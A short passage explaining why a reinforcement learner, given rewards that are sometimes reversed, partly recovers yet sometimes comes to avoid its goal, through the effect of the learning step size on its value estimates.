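The partial recovery is still surprising, because reaching the goal remained worthwhile on average. With a true reward of 1, the average observed reward was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while failing to reach the goal earned 0. A likely explanation is that each new reward moved the learner's estimate an eighth of the way towards that reward. Starting from 0.4, three reversed rewards in a row make the estimate negative, and the learner then avoids the goal. Smaller steps would make this rarer, but the learner would also correct its estimates more slowly once the rewards were accurate again.
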